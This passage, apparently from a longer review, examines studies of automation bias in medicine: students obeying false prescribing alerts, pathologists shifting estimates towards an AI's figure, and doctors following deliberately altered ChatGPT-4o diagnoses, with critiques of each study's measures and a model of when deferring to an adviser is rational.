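Students seldom left out a safe medicine in the scenarios without alerts, so the false alerts account for most of the errors. They don't account for all of them, because an alert came up only after a student had entered the medicine, and in 13 of the 160 errors in the uninterrupted scenarios, the student never entered it. The group's later analysis leaves these cases out.

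Caution may have contributed, since removing a medicine can seem safer. Removing it was also less work, because clinicians had to give a reason only when they overrode an alert.

### Obeying an alert after opening the reference

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the system's log to find out which handbook pages the students had opened. They left out the interrupted scenarios because the interruption came while students were reading the handbook. That left 227 cases in which a student saw a false alert.

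| Handbook page for the medicine in the false alert | Cases | Student obeyed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 111 | 51 (45.9%) |
| Not opened | 116 | 96 (82.8%) |

Of the 147 errors, 96 (65%) involved incomplete checking. In the other 51 (35%), the student had opened the page. Students clearly made fewer errors when they opened it, but part of the difference may come from which students did so. A student who already suspected the alert was wrong had more reason to open the page, and might have overridden the alert anyway. In 20 cases, students rejected the alert without opening the page.

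Lyell and colleagues liken the 51 errors to looking without seeing, citing the Berlin experiments. Their data can't establish this, because nobody asked the students what they had read. Some may have understood that the handbook contradicted the alert but discounted the handbook because they thought it safer to leave the medicine out.

The system required students who overrode a false alert to give a reason, and many referred to the handbook. One wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information". Students who removed the medicine did not have to give a reason. If they had, their answers would have helped to separate those who had missed the contradiction from those who had noticed it and sided with the alert.

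Opening a handbook page is also weaker evidence of a complete check than opening a reading in the Berlin simulation, because each reading was a single figure and the handbook page was text. To check the alert, the prescribing student had to notice that the page didn't mention the danger, which takes more reading than finding a danger that is mentioned. The researchers also counted a page as opened whether the student opened it before or after the alert appeared, so the count could include students who had read the page beforehand to find the dose and weren't checking the alert's claim.

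Even in the scenarios without alerts, students who opened the handbook page for the dangerous medicine prescribed it anyway in 40 of 113 cases (35%). Some may have skimmed the page, and others may not have connected it with the patient's history. So part of the failure to use the handbook's information probably comes from inexperience or the page's layout, and would remain even if the alerts were perfect.

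Among students who opened at least one page of the handbook, those who obeyed a false alert had spent 23.6% of their time on it, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. These figures include time spent on every medicine in the scenario, so they don't show that the students in the 51 cases had read the decisive page too quickly.

In a separate analysis published in 2018, the same group found that students who missed a dangerous medicine had experienced lower cognitive load, meaning they had put less mental effort into the task. They found no such difference for commission errors, which Lyell and colleagues call curious. One would expect this result if some of the students who obeyed false alerts had thought about the conflict and decided wrongly, but dealing with an alert may take effort in any case, which could hide a difference.

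### What alerts and workload did to checking

The false alerts also changed where students looked. Students opened the page for the medicine in the false alert in 49% of cases, but opened the page for the dangerous medicine in only 15%, compared with 47% when there were no alerts. An alert therefore prompts a check of the medicine it concerns and seems to discourage checks of everything else. This may be why students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 78% of the scenarios with incorrect alerts, compared with 49% of those without alerts and 8% of those with correct ones.

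Students did not make more commission errors when they had more work. They obeyed the false alert slightly less often with eight medicines than with three, and less often after an interruption, but neither difference was statistically significant. They spent 19.5% of their time on the handbook with eight medicines and 33.6% with three. The median scenario took about five and a half minutes with eight medicines and under three minutes with three, so students read for roughly a minute in both cases and seem to have spread that reading over more medicines when the list was long.

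This is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in both the short and the long scenarios, which suggests that the long ones were not much harder. The interruption was a single dose calculation, and the half-finished prescription was still on the screen afterwards. The students also had no time limit and no other patients to look after.

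### Pathologists who changed a correct estimate

Lyell's group could tell which participants had opened the evidence. Researchers who study experienced clinicians more often measure changed judgements, in which a clinician answers correctly without advice and then incorrectly after seeing wrong advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this measure to 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in images of stained tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round,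 a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

The errors came from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The screen also showed the cells the AI had detected and some example images as an explanation.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level required for one common test. They defined automation bias as changing a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%. In another 29, participants changed a wrong estimate to a correct one after correct advice.

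The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the error was impossible because the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. The rate among judgements where the error was possible must be higher, but Rosbach and colleagues don't report how many of these there were. The choice of denominator can make a large difference. In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted an AI system's error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so pathologists adopted its error in 10% of the cases where it made one.

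A bigger problem is that people's estimates of percentages by eye vary from one attempt to the next. A pathologist who estimates 27% may estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. If the AI's estimate is also below 25%, the study counts the change as automation bias. Comparing the participants with a group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how often this happens. The existing data could also provide a rough check by showing how often participants changed from right to wrong when the AI was right, since following its advice could not have moved them across the 25% cutoff in those cases.

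The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* had only just given their first answer when the advice appeared, but after the two-week gap the pathologists may well have forgotten theirs. They were judging the image afresh with the AI's figure beside it, so a changed answer does not mean that they consciously set aside their own view.

Time pressure did not make the error more common, as it occurred in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made the errors larger, because the wrong second estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without. But a gap this large could easily arise by chance, because each group had only 19 errors and their sizes varied widely.

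The study cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Like the X-rays in the eye-tracking study, the image was always on the screen, and the published analysis includes no record of looking or zooming and no questions about what participants had noticed. Someone who made the error may have stopped examining the tissue once they had the AI's estimate, examined it without taking in how few tumour cells there were, or estimated correctly and then moved their answer towards the AI's.

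### The pull of a number on the screen

That last possibility resembles anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. A pathologist can therefore be anchored without considering whether the AI is a good adviser.

Rosbach and colleagues separate anchoring from automation bias by measuring it differently. Automation bias is a change from the right side of 25% to the wrong side. Anchoring is a shift towards the AI's figure by any amount, whether or not it leads to an error. If *I* is the first estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the final one, they measure the shift as

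reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

A score of 0 means the participant repeated their first estimate, and a score of 1 means they adopted the AI's. The two invented cases below show how much the measures can differ.

| True share of tumour cells | First estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | Reliance | Counts as automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 20% | 24% | 0.50 | Yes |
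| 70% | 70% | 30% | 32% | 0.95 | No |

The first pathologist's estimate moved by four points and crossed the 25% threshold. The second pathologist almost entirely abandoned an accurate estimate, but stayed above 25% throughout.

The average reliance score was 0.51. In a statistical model that predicted the participant's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's estimate, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues take these figures as evidence of moderate anchoring.

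The figures could look much the same even if the AI had no influence on the pathologists. If a pathologist ignored the AI completely in the second round, the first estimate, the final estimate and the AI's estimate would be three separate estimates of the same quantity. If their errors were independent and similar in size, the final estimate would be as likely to fall near the AI's as near the first, and the reliance score would average 0.5. The statistical model would also give the AI a positive weight, because the AI and the pathologist assess the same tissue. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that such weights are hard to interpret if judge and adviser have the same information.

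The AI probably had some influence. If pathologists had ignored it, personal habits such as estimating high would have brought their two estimates closer together and pushed the score below 0.5. Their average error also fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 in the round with AI. But no group repeated the task without AI, so the size of the influence is uncertain.

The same doubt applies to the effect of time pressure on anchoring. Reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The AI may have influenced hurried participants more, but they were also less accurate in the unaided round, and less accurate estimates are usually less repeatable. A hurried pathologist's second estimate would therefore tend to be further from the first even if the AI had no extra influence, which alone raises the reliance score.

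Even if pathologists' estimates do move towards the AI's figure, the pathologists may be adjusting them deliberately because the system seems competent, rather than anchoring. An experimenter could test this by giving some participants the same figure and saying that it belonged to another patient's sample. These participants would have no reason to treat the figure as advice, so if their estimates moved just as far towards it, they would be anchoring.

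Participants with more years of experience had lower reliance scores. Those who felt more confident while using the AI had higher scores, and Rosbach and colleagues present this confidence as a possible cause of reliance. It could also be a result, because a pathologist who agrees with the system has a reason to feel confident.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A prescribing alert or a percentage comes with little explanation, but a language model can give a paragraph of reasons for a diagnosis, and those reasons may be persuasive even when the diagnosis is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in 2025 to test how such advice affects doctors.

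The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The 22 doctors in the control group got the recommendations unaltered. For the 22 in the treatment group, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

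Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

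The averages understate how often the treatment group erred in the altered cases. If the averages cover all six cases, and if the treatment group did as well as the control group on the three unaltered ones, its doctors chose the wrong diagnosis in about 38% of the altered ones, compared with under 10% for doctors with good advice.

Not all of that gap consists of commission errors, however. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar (2025) treats a larger difference in scores between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the control group had correct advice, so doctors in the treatment group lost that help as well as seeing the errors. Suppose that doctors are right 75% of the time on their own and 90% with correct advice, and that they ignore every wrong recommendation. The groups would still differ by 15 points on the altered cases, although nobody had followed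 bad advice. A third group without any advice would have shown how much of the gap was harm from the wrong advice. The prescribing experiment had such a comparison, which makes its error rates easier to interpret.

There is little published evidence on whether clinicians check the advice they receive. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The others can't have followed its errors, so the rate of following them was probably higher among those who read the advice than the group average. The results do not show whether doctors who read a wrong diagnosis went back to the case or looked anything up.

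The main result can't separate incomplete checking, looking without seeing and discounting, because it combines evidence, diagnoses and next steps in a single percentage. The scoring might have helped to separate them, because doctors had to give evidence for and against their diagnoses. A doctor who wrote down a finding that contradicted the model's diagnosis and chose that diagnosis anyway must have discounted the finding. A doctor who left the finding out may have overlooked it or thought it too unimportant to mention.

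### Whether fluent reasons hide the contrary evidence

NEJM Clinician describes the danger as a "fluency trap", in which a language model makes errors that sound plausible. Such errors could mislead a doctor in at least two ways. The doctor may stop searching, which would be incomplete checking, because the model's reasons cover questions that the doctor would otherwise have looked up. The reasons may also lead the doctor to discount contrary evidence. If the model adds that a normal blood test does not rule out the disease, a doctor can read the test correctly, remember it, and still give it too little weight.

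The trial in Pakistan doesn't show which of these happened, or whether fluency mattered at all. Both groups got fluent recommendations, which differed only in correctness. Doctors might have followed a bare wrong diagnosis just as often.

Studies that do vary the explanation have had different results. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists got GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that detailed reasons mainly mislead. But overall accuracy combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so detailed reasons may have helped radiologists notice wrong advice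 or may only have persuaded them to accept more of the correct advice.

In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues using written cases, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect (summarised in *AI Consilium*, 2026). Because the explanations were pictures, the experiment provides little evidence about how clinicians respond to fluent written arguments.

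A more direct test would give every doctor the same wrong diagnosis but vary the reasons given for it. One group would get no reasons, another would get reasons that omit the contradictory finding, and a third would get reasons that mention the finding and explain it away. Doctors would have to open tabs to see the test results, so that a log could record who opened them, and they would answer a question about the finding right after deciding. If reasons stop people searching, the second and third groups would open fewer tabs than the first. If reasons lead people to discount what they find, more doctors in the third group would report the finding correctly and still accept the diagnosis.

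### Deferring to a better adviser

Many of these clinicians arguably did nothing wrong. If an adviser is right more often than a clinician, following it when the two disagree will usually give the better answer, though even this good policy will sometimes lead to an error. On this view, a commission error may be bad luck rather than bias.

The argument is sound as far as it goes. Let *p* be the chance that a doctor is right alone and *q* the chance that the adviser is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the adviser are

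*q*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *q*).

The adviser is the better bet whenever *q* is larger than *p*. For a doctor who is right 75% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Adviser is right | Chance that the adviser is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% |

Whether it was reasonable to defer therefore depends on how good the participants had reason to think the adviser was. The prescribing students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate, but each student had three scenarios with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. Compared with having no alerts, students made 59% fewer prescribing errors of all kinds with correct alerts and 87% more with incorrect ones. If students behaved the same way whatever the mix, the alerts would have had to be correct in about 60% of scenarios before they did more good than harm. They were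 correct in only half, but a student who didn't look anything up could not have known that.

Students who believed the experimenters could thus have had a reason to follow an alert without checking it, particularly since checking took time. But the experimenters had also told students to check every alert, which weakens this reason. It also does not apply to students who opened the handbook and understood it, because they knew that it disagreed with the alert and which of the two to believe.

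The pathologists' reliance on the AI is easier to defend. Rosbach and colleagues do not report telling the pathologists how accurate the AI was, but it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 (56%) of the 531 cases where the two were not equally close. When two estimates are about equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them gives a smaller error than either alone. Giving the AI about half the weight is therefore close to what a sensible person would choose, and Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually give advice less weight than this. Even so, 38 changes at the 25% line were for the worse and 29 for the better, although a difference of that size could be chance.

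Doctors in the language-model trial may also have had reason to defer to the model. *AI Consilium* describes an earlier randomised trial in which GPT-4 performed well alone, but doctors with access to it did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. Those doctors may have lost accuracy by relying on it too little. A doctor who expected the model to be right 90% of the time would have followed the policy in the second row of the table. But the last row applied to the treatment group, because the researchers had altered half of the recommendations.

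But evidence in a particular case can outweigh a good general record. The doctor in the second row begins with odds of three to one in favour of the model. If the case includes a test result that is ten times as likely under the doctor's own diagnosis as under the model's, and neither diagnosis yet reflects it, the odds fall to three to ten, and the chance that the model is right falls from 75% to 23%. A doctor who has noticed the result and knows what it means can no longer justify following the model by its record. A doctor who follows the model without having noticed the result may be deferring sensibly on the available evidence, but will give the same wrong answer as one who noticed it and deferred anyway.
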